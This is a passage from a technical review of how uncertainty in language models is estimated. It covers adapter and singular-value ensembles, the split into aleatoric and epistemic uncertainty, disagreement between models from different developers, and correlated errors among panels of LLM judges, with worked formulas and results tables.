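If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16.8 million entries. At a rank of 8, B_m has 8 columns and A_m has 8 rows, so the two together have 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many. An ensemble of adapters takes four steps:

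1. Load the pretrained model once and freeze its weights.
2. For each member, fill A_m with random numbers and B_m with zeros. The correction is then zero, so every member starts out equivalent to the pretrained model.
3. Train each member's two matrices separately on questions with known answers, in a different order for each member.
4. Run the model once with each adapter and average the probabilities.

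One adapter for LLaMA-13b takes 30 MB. Wang and colleagues found that an ensemble of five adapters usually had better accuracy and calibration than one adapter on six multiple-choice question sets. The ensemble's calibration could still be very poor. On science and mathematics questions with only 411 training examples, it was 41% accurate and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.40.

### Singular value ensembles

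Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, train even fewer numbers. They use the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as W = UΣVᵀ. Multiplying an input by W amounts to splitting it into perpendicular directions (V), scaling each direction by a number called its singular value (Σ), and mapping the results to output directions (U). The members share the directions and differ in the scaling:

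1. Decompose each weight matrix and freeze U and V.
2. Give each member its own copy of the singular values, multiplying each value by 1 + ε, where ε is a small random number, typically around 0.01 in size.
3. Train all the members together on the same examples. Only the singular values, the constants that some layers add and each member's output layer change.
4. Average the members' probabilities.

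For the matrix above, each member needs 4,096 singular values, a sixteenth as many values as the adapter. With eight members based on BERT, a small older language model, a deep ensemble takes 700% more memory than a single model, while adapters take 10.3% more and singular values take 1.0% more. None of the three saves computation when answering, because every member still processes the question.

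### Separating disagreement from the members' own uncertainty

A little algebra proves the formula given earlier, in which total uncertainty is the members' average entropy plus their disagreement. Let p_m(y) be member m's probability for answer y, and let p̄(y) be the average over all M members. The entropy of the averaged prediction is:

H(p̄) = −Σ_y p̄(y) log p̄(y) = −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_y p_m(y) log p̄(y)

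The second form only writes out the average in front of the logarithm. Next, replace −log p̄(y) with the equal quantity −log p_m(y) + log(p_m(y) / p̄(y)). The sum then separates:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m Σ_y p_m(y) log(p_m(y) / p̄(y))

The second term, the disagreement, is never negative and is zero only if all members give identical probabilities. Statisticians call it mutual information. It measures how much an answer drawn from a randomly chosen member reveals, on average, about which member produced it.

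Suppose two members give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits, so disagreement accounts for the other 0.53 bits. Two members that both give 0.5 have the same total entropy but no disagreement.

| Probabilities of "yes" | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of members | Disagreement |
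|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The formula classifies the uncertainty in the second row as aleatoric, but both members may lack the same fact. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) points out that the average entropy of the members includes any epistemic uncertainty they all share. In the third row, disagreement would be zero even if the right answer were "no".

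Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, found a pattern like the second row in practice. They trained five adapters for Mistral-7B on commonsense questions and tested them on science and mathematics. Many of the wrong answers had high entropy but little disagreement. The members of another ensemble, trained on science and mathematics, tended to disagree more on new questions from those subjects than on commonsense or social-science questions, which they had not been trained on. High disagreement is therefore not a reliable sign that a topic was missing from the fine-tuning data.

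Disagreement alone is also a weaker guide to errors than total uncertainty. In one image-classification test by Turkoglu and colleagues, a singular value ensemble was 85.8% accurate overall. Keeping the 80% of images with the highest averaged confidence raised accuracy to 94.4%, while keeping the 80% with the least disagreement raised it to 92.6%. Many errors occur on images that are hard for all the members, and disagreement does not reveal those errors.

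For longer text, the same calculation works one token at a time. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) scores a response by averaging the disagreement over the 7% of tokens where it is highest.

### From one member to sixteen

Turkoglu and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-7B ensembles of different sizes on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Log loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the right answer, so lower is better.

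| Members | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.2% | 0.121 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 84.5% | 0.085 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 84.9% | 0.058 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 85.7% | 0.052 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 85.8% | 0.038 | 0.43 |

Calibration improved with each increase in ensemble size, and the first four members provided about three quarters of the total reduction in ECE. Accuracy barely changed after eight members. Log loss moved unevenly, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise. On an easier task, identifying flowers in photographs, four members were enough for the best accuracy and calibration.

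The study also lists a much higher ECE on ARC-Easy, 0.090, for a five-member adapter ensemble, but this isn't a fair comparison with the singular-value ensemble. The adapter figures are the ones Wang and colleagues published for LLaMA-13b, a different base model, and the singular-value ensemble has sixteen members.

Some of the improvement in calibration comes from training fewer parameters, which a single model can do too. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, BERT had an ECE of 0.064 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.040 after fine-tuning one set of singular values. An ensemble of eight reduced it only to 0.028. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) similarly found that one model with an adapter was better calibrated in most experiments than an ensemble of 16 separate networks. An ensemble's low ECE is therefore weak evidence that its members disagree usefully.

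### Starting too close together or too far apart

In a singular value ensemble, the size of the initial random change determines how different the members become. Turkoglu and colleagues tested several sizes on the flower photographs, with four members:

| Typical initial change | Accuracy | ECE | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.8% | 0.020 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 94.6% | 0.008 | 0.039 |
| 1% | 94.8% | 0.007 | 0.039 |
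| 5% | 91.8% | 0.010 | 0.065 |
| 10% | 76.3% | 0.027 | 0.106 |

With no initial change, the members received identical updates and remained identical, so four were no better than one. A change of 0.1% was enough to make them differ. At 10%, the members disagreed almost three times as much as at 1%, but the additional disagreement came from damaged members. Accuracy had dropped by 18 points, and calibration was worse than with identical members.

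Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they rewarded members for differing during training. Disagreement rose, but the individual members got worse, which cancelled most of the benefit. *POETS* (2026) made adapters more diverse by raising their rank from 16 to 256 and weighting the training examples differently for each member. *LoRA-Ensemble* advises keeping the rank low unless accuracy requires more, because a high rank can harm calibration.

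### Separate ensembles for each kind of uncertainty

The number of members needed may depend on which part of the uncertainty they estimate. Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling*, split uncertainty using variance instead of entropy. For a yes-or-no question:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of (p_m − p̄)² + average of p_m(1 − p_m)

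For two members that assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 0.25 = 0.16 + 0.09, where the first term on the right is again disagreement, or epistemic uncertainty, and the second is aleatoric uncertainty. For two members that both assign 0.5, it gives 0.25 = 0 + 0.25.

The epistemic term came from an ensemble trained on the dataset's official answers. The aleatoric term came from a second ensemble, which started from the first one's weights and was trained to predict how medical experts had voted. The second ensemble is therefore meant to measure how ambiguous experts find a question, which the spread of a model's own answers may not reflect.

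On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, the study discarded the most uncertain answers step by step and compared the accuracy of the rest with what a perfect ranking would give. For the epistemic term, four models did about as well as ten. For the aleatoric term, the results kept improving up to ten models, the largest number tested. Two ensembles of four also did better than one ensemble of ten that supplied both terms. The study doesn't explain why the aleatoric term needed more models. The reason may be that only two experts had voted on each question, which would make the votes hard to learn and each model's estimate noisy.

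The evidence is limited, with 450 training questions and an accuracy of 71%, and it covers ranking but not calibration. AUROC rose modestly, from 0.693 for a single model to 0.709 for one ensemble and 0.732 for the pair of ensembles. Using the experts' actual votes for the aleatoric term gave 0.818.

### What the copies still share

Ensemble members that differ only in their adapters or singular values share the same pretraining data and most of the same weights. Turkoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the members of their singular value ensemble can inherit the base model's biases and false associations. In their image test, the ensemble's average disagreement on familiar kinds of images was 0.007, compared with 0.110 for a deep ensemble. Both figures slightly more than tripled on unfamiliar images. The singular value ensemble's disagreement still worked as a relative signal, but its absolute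 size is a poor measure of how much the model doesn't know.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the cost of a shared history directly. They trained small language models part of the way, split each into copies that saw the remaining data in different orders, and compared these with models trained separately from the start. Their measure of disagreement was how much lower the log loss of the pooled prediction was than that of the average member. The loss of disagreement followed a simple curve:

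share of disagreement lost ≈ 0.857 × (fraction of training shared)^0.445

Copies that split halfway through training retain about 37% of the disagreement between separately trained models. Extrapolating the curve to a split with 10% of training left gives about 18%. Pairs of adapters disagreed only a quarter to half as much as full copies that split at the same point, 62.5% of the way through training. The curve implies that full copies retain about 30% at that point, so the adapters retained very roughly 8% to 15%.

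Adapters all start from the same model, which also changes where the variety among them comes from. Wang and colleagues found that the order of the training data contributed more to this variety than the adapters' random starting values did. In networks with different starting weights, also varying the data order added only about 4% to the disagreement.

Even full fine-tuning may not make copies of one model different enough. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned all the weights of copies of one pretrained model to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. The averaged predictions were well calibrated, but disagreement among the copies correlated only weakly with the size of the error, with a rank correlation of 0.25 for three members and 0.36 for 42. Using disagreement to choose new training examples was no better than choosing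 at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared pretraining was the cause and suggested pretraining several models instead. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) also reports poor uncertainty estimates from adapters that differed only in their random starting values, and suggests that a lack of diversity may be the cause.

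All these methods require access to a model's weights, so the experiments used open or purpose-built models, most of them small. The singular value study covered models with 22 million to 7 billion parameters, and the largest model in the adapter study by Wang and colleagues had 13 billion. Most of the tests had a fixed set of possible answers, which makes averaging probabilities easy. Someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't create copies with different weights, but can compare its answers with those of another company's model.

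## Disagreement between different models

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, more samples only make it look more certain, and copies with slightly different weights often repeat the mistake. A model from another developer may answer differently. In an example from *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026), Llama 3 8B confidently answered "1942" when asked what year the United States entered the Second World War. The correct year is 1941, and a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, gave "1942" a low probability.

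Researchers have checked one model's answers against another's since at least 2023, when *SAC3* combined two models' answers to a question and to rewordings of it into one consistency score. The check only works if the models make different mistakes, but Ding found that GPT-4.1 and some Claude models chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict.

### Similarity within and between models

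Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measure how far a model's answers differ from those of other models, using only the text of the answers. The method has five steps:

1. Sample n answers from the model under test and n from each of m other models.
2. Turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity s of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 for identical answers and lower for answers that differ in meaning.
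3. Average the similarity over all pairs of the tested model's own answers. One minus this average is the aleatoric uncertainty.
4. Average the similarity between the tested model's answers and the other models' answers. One minus this average is the total uncertainty.
5. Subtract the aleatoric from the total uncertainty to get the epistemic uncertainty.

If r_k is the tested model's answer number k, and q_ij is answer number j from model i, then:

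aleatoric = 1 − (1/n²) Σ_k Σ_j s(r_k, r_j)

total = 1 − (1/(m n²)) Σ_i Σ_k Σ_j s(r_k, q_ij)

epistemic = total − aleatoric

Suppose there are two other models, and the tested model gives two answers with a similarity of 0.9. Its answers have an average similarity of 0.7 to the first model's answers and 0.5 to the second's, so the total uncertainty is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The formula for aleatoric uncertainty also compares each answer with itself, so its four similarities are 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.9. They average 0.95, which gives an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.05. Subtracting this from the total gives an epistemic uncertainty of 0.35.

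### Comparing an answer with itself

These self-comparisons bias the estimate downward. The two answers in the example differ by 0.1, but the formula gives 0.05. The missing 0.05 is wrongly counted as epistemic uncertainty, which should be 0.30. In general, with n answers, the formula gives (n − 1)/n of the average difference between distinct answers, which is 90% with ten answers and 50% with two.

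The bias has little effect on the main comparison between aleatoric and total uncertainty. The formula for total uncertainty only compares answers from different models, so it never compares an answer with itself. The aleatoric baseline uses ten answers and shrinks by the same 10% on every question, so its ranking of the questions and its AUROC stay the same.

The epistemic score does change, because with two answers it includes half of the aleatoric uncertainty. This bias is close to zero when a model's answers are nearly identical, so it can't explain what Hamidieh and colleagues found on such questions.

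### Ten answers from one model or from five

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five open models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They used 100 prompts from each of ten tasks, covering question answering, mathematics, translation and summarisation. A larger Llama model compared the answers with reference answers to decide which were right. To keep the number of samples equal, they computed total uncertainty from two answers by each of the five models and aleatoric uncertainty from ten answers by one model. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the five models:

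| Task | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several articles) | 0.582 | 0.654 | 0.733 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.800 |
| German–English translation | 0.742 | 0.704 | 0.867 |
| XSum (summarising news) | 0.603 | 0.527 | 0.707 |
| NQ-open (questions from real users) | 0.676 | 0.533 | 0.727 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.774 | 0.600 | 0.817 |
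| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 0.716 | 0.520 | 0.753 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.617 | 0.529 | 0.651 |
| QASPER (questions on scientific papers) | 0.610 | 0.531 | 0.642 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.533 | 0.541 | 0.557 |

Total uncertainty had the highest average AUROC on every task. Epistemic uncertainty alone was close to chance on most of them, so it can supplement the spread of a model's own answers but not replace it. The gains on CoQA and translation are less certain because the models got over 90% of these prompts right, so each AUROC depends on only three to nine wrong answers. HotpotQA is better evidence because the models made far more mistakes on it.

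Taking more samples from one model did not match the gain from using several models. In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, twenty answers from one model had an average AUROC of 0.77, while a single answer from each of five models had 0.89. The exact size of the gain is unclear because the AUROC for two answers from each model is 0.87 in this comparison but 0.82 in the main results. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the method also raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

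The benefit for selective answering was smaller. When the system answered the 80% of HotpotQA questions with the lowest uncertainty, accuracy was 69.2% with total uncertainty and 66.2% with aleatoric uncertainty. On most other tasks, using total uncertainty raised accuracy by about a point or less, and on TruthfulQA it lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%. But when Hamidieh and colleagues averaged the error rate over all thresholds, from answering very few questions to answering all of them, total uncertainty did better on every task. On HotpotQA, it lowered the average error rate from 0.304 to 0.206. Most of the improvement must therefore come from strict thresholds, where the system answers only the questions it ranks as most certain.

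### Where a second model helps most

Hamidieh and colleagues pooled the answers from all tasks and sorted them into three equal groups by aleatoric uncertainty. In the lowest group, where a model's own answers were most alike, wrong answers had clearly higher epistemic uncertainty than right ones. The difference was also significant among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty, where the wrong answers are confident errors that repeated sampling misses. The difference was smaller in the other two groups.

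A common way to save money is to consult a second model only for some answers. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025), for example, does so only when the first model's answers vary by an intermediate amount. According to Hamidieh and colleagues, a rule like this accepts consistent answers without checking them, although a second model is most informative for those answers.

Like semantic entropy, the signal is weak when right answers can differ widely, as with summaries and worked solutions in mathematics.

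Epistemic uncertainty also worked better on tasks where the models got the same questions right. The correlation across tasks was 0.72, which is a rough estimate because there were only about ten tasks. If only one model answers a question correctly, its answer will look doubtful because the others disagree with it. This is a drawback of combining models that get different questions right, even though such models should be better at exposing each other's mistakes. The method works best when the models can answer the same questions and make different mistakes on the rest.

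### Entropy of the pooled answers

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CoE*, propose Collaborative Entropy, which replaces similarity scores with the groups of meanings used for semantic entropy. Each of K models answers several times, and the method sorts all the answers into one shared set of groups. If p_i is model i's distribution over these groups and p̄ is the weighted average of the distributions, then:

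collaborative entropy = (1/K) Σ_i H(p_i) + Σ_i w_i KL(p_i ‖ p̄)

H(p_i) is model i's semantic entropy, w_i is its weight, and KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p / q) measures how far distribution p is from q. With equal weights, the formula separates members' own uncertainty from their disagreement in the same way as in the previous section, so the sum is the entropy of the pooled answers.

When most of the uncertainty is within the models, Sun and colleagues suggest better prompts or more varied sampling. If each model is certain but their answers conflict, the uncertainty can fall only if at least one model changes its answer.

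They tested the score on 200 TriviaQA questions, first with Llama and Qwen, then with Mistral added. The last two columns give the accuracy on the 80% of questions with the lowest uncertainty.

| Score | AUROC, two models | AUROC, three models | Accuracy, two models | Accuracy, three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average semantic entropy | 0.670 | 0.687 | 62.5% | 39.4% |
| Divergence between models | 0.661 | 0.716 | 62.5% | 36.8% |
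| Collaborative Entropy | 0.683 | 0.772 | 59.3% | 39.4% |

The advantage with two models, a rise in AUROC from 0.670 to 0.683, is too small to mean much. With equal weights, average semantic entropy is by definition the same as the within-model part of Collaborative Entropy, yet the paper lists AUROCs of 0.687 and 0.673 for them with three models, a difference as large as the two-model advantage.

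The advantage is larger with three models, but it didn't improve selective answering over average semantic entropy. The rise from 0.683 to 0.772 isn't evidence that a third model helps, because the two tests involved different sets of errors. Accuracy on all questions was 57.5% in the two-model test and 37.5% in the three-model test.

### When the other model is weaker

A weak model may disagree with a strong one because it doesn't know the answer, in which case the disagreement is mostly evidence about the weak model. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that each model's weight should reflect its credibility. They therefore use models of similar size from different developers and weight them equally, reasoning that such models perform about equally well.

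Their own results show that models of similar size can differ in ability. On XSum, 48% of Qwen's summaries were acceptable, against 12% to 20% for the other four models. Epistemic uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.31 for Qwen, so it was usually higher for Qwen's good summaries than for its bad ones. On GSM8K, Llama was the most accurate model at 69%, while Mistral and Gemma got less than 40% right. Adding the other models' answers lowered Llama's AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626. Llama's AUROC also fell on NQ-open, from 0.808 to 0.713, even though its accuracy there was only average, so the weakness of the other models can't be the whole explanation.

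A weaker model can be useful on factual questions. Hamidieh and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 32B with the smaller models on TriviaQA, and total uncertainty still had a higher AUROC than aleatoric uncertainty. *Verify when Uncertain* found that a weaker second model could improve detection of Llama 3 70B's errors on TriviaQA, in a test meant to estimate the best possible performance. When smaller models know most of what the larger model knows, their agreement carries some information.

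Gorbett and Jana examined the effect of ability more directly. Their method has a second model read the first model's answer without writing one of its own, and computes:

cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t ln p_t)

Here p_t is the probability that the second model gives to token t of the answer, and T is the number of tokens. For a one-token answer, a probability of 0.8 gives a perplexity of 1.25, and a probability of 0.01 gives 100. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, this score averaged an AUROC of 0.727 over 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.595 for the entropy of the first model's own token probabilities.

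On MMLU, the AUROC was almost unrelated to how much more accurate the second model was than the first (a correlation of 0.12), and some of the best pairs were models of the same size from different families. On TriviaQA, the correlation was 0.63. Qwen and Mistral differed in accuracy by only one point on TriviaQA, and when Qwen checked Mistral, the AUROC was 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy. Gorbett and Jana think this happened because the two models lacked the same facts. The second model was at least as accurate as the first in every pair they tested, so the results don't show how well a less accurate second model would do.

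When the checker is much stronger than the model it checks, using the checker's answer is usually better than measuring disagreement with it. On GSM8K, testing whether the two models gave the same answer had an AUROC of 0.90, but some of the checkers were right 90% of the time while the models they checked were right less than 40% of the time.

### Choosing which predictions to average

Instead of fixing the set of models in advance, MUSE chooses which predictions to combine for each question. Kruse, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, designed it for yes-or-no questions:

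1. Ask each model the question ten times and record how often it says yes.
2. Resample each model's ten answers many times to get a range of estimates of its probability of "yes".
3. Start with the estimate furthest from 50%, and add the others in order of confidence.
4. After each addition, measure how far the chosen estimates are from their average.
5. Once the set has reached a minimum size, stop when the next estimate would raise this disagreement by more than a fixed tolerance.
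6. Average the chosen estimates.

MUSE measures the distance between two predictions with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the disagreement term from the previous section applied to a pair. The divergence is 0.01 bits between probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and 0.53 bits between 0.9 and 0.1. A second, "conservative" version of MUSE chooses estimates that keep both the disagreement and the members' own entropy low.

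Kruse and colleagues report that their method gives better calibration and ranking than single models and simple averages, but their results are mixed. In one test, four models judged whether candidate answers to TruthfulQA questions were true. The version of the method they highlight used only the two strongest models and had an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.38. DS-Qwen, the larger of the two with 32 billion parameters, had a lower AUROC (0.63) when sampled alone, but a much better ECE (0.19) and a better Brier score (0.30 against 0.39).

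MUSE's AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.59 when all four models were available. Kruse and colleagues argue that the method doesn't include weak models blindly, because the conservative version chose Mistral, the weakest model on this test, slightly less often than the standard version did. But the conservative version also included Gemma's predictions 64% of the time and DS-Qwen's only 8% of the time, although DS-Qwen was better. The selection favours confident predictions that are close to one another, and such predictions can still be wrong. An earlier version of the paper, *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Multi-LLM Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), notes that performance drops when weak or noisy models dominate the pool.

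Results on hospital records also varied by task. In predicting stays of at least seven days, MUSE had a slightly higher AUROC than a plain average of all models (0.60 against 0.58), but its Brier score was worse (0.26 against 0.08). The two methods predicted deaths in hospital almost equally well. MUSE looked better at predicting stays of at least three days, with a Brier score of 0.28 against 0.41. But the plain average's reported ECE on that task, 0.07, is too low to be consistent with a Brier score of 0.41, so the comparison is doubtful.

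### Learning which agreement to trust

Questions with known answers offer a more direct way to find out which models to trust. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a separate program to estimate the probability that each model's answer is right. Its inputs include:

- how similar the answer is to the other models' answers, and the size of the group it belongs to
- the length and wording of the answer
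- another model's rating of the reasoning
- the model's stated confidence and token probabilities
- which model wrote the answer, and how accurate that model was on the training questions

The program can therefore learn that agreement between two particular models is stronger evidence of a correct answer in mathematics than on questions about popular myths. Kallem used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and about 3,200 training questions from four sets. On new questions from the same sets, the best version chose the right answer 60.3% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the best single model and 52.2% for a majority vote. When it gave a probability between 80% and 90%, it was right about 78% of the time. The best single model was right about 65% of the time at the same confidence, and its Brier score was about 10% worse.

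The features that measured agreement, similarity and grouping, mattered most. In tests with a simpler version of the program, removing them lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, while removing confidence and information about the models lowered it by 3.8. Kallem didn't recalibrate the single model on the same labelled questions, so part of the improvement in calibration may come from the labels alone.

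The figures should also be treated with some caution, because parts of the paper are inconsistent. It reports sampling 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which has only 817. It also describes a case in which most of the models repeat a myth while two others don't, which is impossible with the three models it used.

The method needs labels, which limits where it can be used. Patterns of agreement may differ on new kinds of questions, and Kallem notes that the program needs retraining or adapting whenever one of the underlying models changes. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) proposes a simpler way to assign trust, weighting each model by the quality of its uncertainty estimates so that unreliable models affect the result less.

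*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) combines models' answers without labels, using patterns of agreement across a set of questions. It assumes that the models' answers are independent given the correct answer, so if two models share a misconception, the method can count their shared error as independent support.

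## Nine judges that count as two, and 67 models that fail together

A vote among different models helps most when the models fail on different questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the first large study of whether they do, had discouraging results. It compared 71 models on 14,042 exam questions with four options, and 349 models on 12,032 questions with up to ten. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would have given 33% and 13%.

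Models from the same company agreed more than others, but so did accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, this overstated the accuracy of models weaker than that one, because wrong answers that matched its own counted as correct.

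These percentages describe which wrong answers two models choose when both fail. They don't measure how often models fail together or how much a panel's vote is worth.

### The effective number of votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated the value of a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The panel judged 1,000 items from each of three language inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as the right answer.

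For each judge, Kohli recorded a 1 for every error and a 0 for every right answer. On MNLI, the correlation between two judges' records averaged 0.391 over the 36 possible pairs.

A short calculation, which *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out in full, turns this correlation into an effective number of votes. Suppose each of k judges has error rate p, and any two have correlation r. Each judge's record then has variance p(1 − p), and each pair has covariance r × p(1 − p). The variance of the judges' sum contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances. Dividing by k² gives the variance of their average:

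Var(average) = p(1 − p) × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For n independent judges, the variance would be p(1 − p) / n. The two are equal when:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

As k grows, n approaches 1/r, or about 2.6. A panel with the same average correlation would therefore never be worth more than about 2.6 independent votes, however many judges it had. Panels of five already averaged 1.96.

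The derivation assumes equal error rates. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that if the rates differ, the formula describes an average of errors rescaled to the same variance. This makes little difference here, because the nine judges' error rates on MNLI all lay between 28% and 36%. A second method, which doesn't assume equal correlations, gave 2.16.

Kohli also calculated how accurate the vote would have been if the judges' errors had been independent. The table includes a fourth test, RewardBench, in which the judges chose the better of two replies.

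| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the nine-judge vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy of independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The MNLI prediction of 94% is higher than the 87% calculated earlier for nine voters with 68% accuracy. The earlier example had only two possible answers, while MNLI has three labels, so wrong votes can split between the two incorrect ones.

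The best judge is a demanding comparison, since Kohli identified it using the right answers. Someone without labelled items wouldn't know which judge to pick. The average judge got about 68% of the MNLI items right, so the vote improved on it by about four points.

Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the temperature hardly affected the result. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the vote's accuracy to 69.2%. Althoubi's results on reasoning and repeated errors are consistent with this.

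### The accuracy of each vote split

For anyone using agreement as confidence, the most useful figures are the accuracies for each split of the vote. These are the MNLI results for items on which the judges used at most two labels:

| Votes | Items | Vote share | Majority right | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 319 | 100% | 90.9% | almost 100% |
| 8 to 1 | 178 | 89% | 78.7% | 99.9% |
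| 7 to 2 | 132 | 78% | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| 6 to 3 | 144 | 67% | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| 5 to 4 | 116 | 56% | 46.6% | 72.1% |

Treating the votes as independent would make a seven-to-two majority look almost certain to be right, but such majorities were wrong more than a third of the time. The majority's share of the vote also overstates its accuracy, but by much less. Across all splits, including those with three labels, the vote share differs from the accuracy by about 9 percentage points on average. Recalibrating the share on labelled items could remove most of that gap if new items resembled the old ones.

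### Contested items, hard items and the limits of the formula

Some of the answers counted as shared errors may not be wrong. Kohli drew a third of the items from those people disagreed on most, where the most common label may be little more than a popular opinion. All nine judges got 51 MNLI items wrong, and 36 of these came from the most contested third. On average, 35% of people had also chosen the panel's "wrong" label. But contested items explain only a small part of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

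Difficulty is harder to rule out, because judges that reason separately will still make correlated errors if some items are hard for all of them. Kohli's prediction for independent votes adjusts for this by sorting items into three groups by how much people disagreed. The adjustment explained only 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI, or 13.5% with ten groups. Both groupings are coarse and measure difficulty for people. An item that people find easy can still mislead every model, so a measure of difficulty for models would probably explain more.

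The study therefore can't distinguish a misconception the models share from an item that is simply hard for models. The distinction matters for improving the panel, but much less for deciding how much to trust its vote, because the majority is wrong in either case.

The effective number of votes describes the variance of an average, which can be a poor guide to the accuracy of a majority, as Kohli's comparison with people shows. By the same formula, ten people were worth 5.8 votes on MNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. Kohli simulated the ten people by drawing at random from the hundred labels available for each item, so their votes on any given item were independent. Their errors were correlated only because some items were more contested than others.

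The MNLI figure implies a correlation of about 0.08 between people, so all hundred are worth only about 11 independent votes. Yet their majority is right on every item, because it defines the right answer. A low effective number of votes is a good reason to doubt that the members provide independent evidence, but it doesn't determine how often their majority is right.

### Larger panels

A panel of 21 judges had almost the same effective size but a better result. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) gave seven models three prompts each and had them check 12,726 product descriptions. Each judge decided whether a stated attribute, such as the colour black, was correct, incorrect or impossible to determine from the text. The correlation between judges' errors averaged 0.53 for the same model with different prompts, 0.34 for different models and 0.36 overall. The 21 judges were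 therefore worth 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36) ≈ 2.6 independent votes.

The judges' majority vote was right 95.2% of the time, against 92.1% for the best judge, so a panel worth fewer than three votes can still beat all its members. The size of this lead is uncertain because the panel's votes helped determine the answer key. Scarinci and colleagues accepted a label without human review when the panel's majority matched the label that the description was written to fit, as it did for 89% of the products. An audit suggests that 2.4% of these accepted labels are wrong. Correcting them would lower the panel's accuracy by about two percentage points and might raise or lower the best judge's.

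Unanimity was a stronger sign that a label was correct here than in Kohli's test. An expert checked 100 of the accepted labels on which all 21 judges agreed and found no errors, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. The answers to these questions are usually in the product text, so the judges are less likely to share a misreading.

Other groups of models have similarly low ceilings. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations between 13 judges of 0.49 on two sets of rated replies and 0.71 on a third, which put the ceilings at about 2.0 and 1.4 votes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, three models' forecasting errors have a correlation of 0.77, so the three models together are worth 1.2 votes. That paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters, which would make three people worth 1.9 to 2.5 votes.

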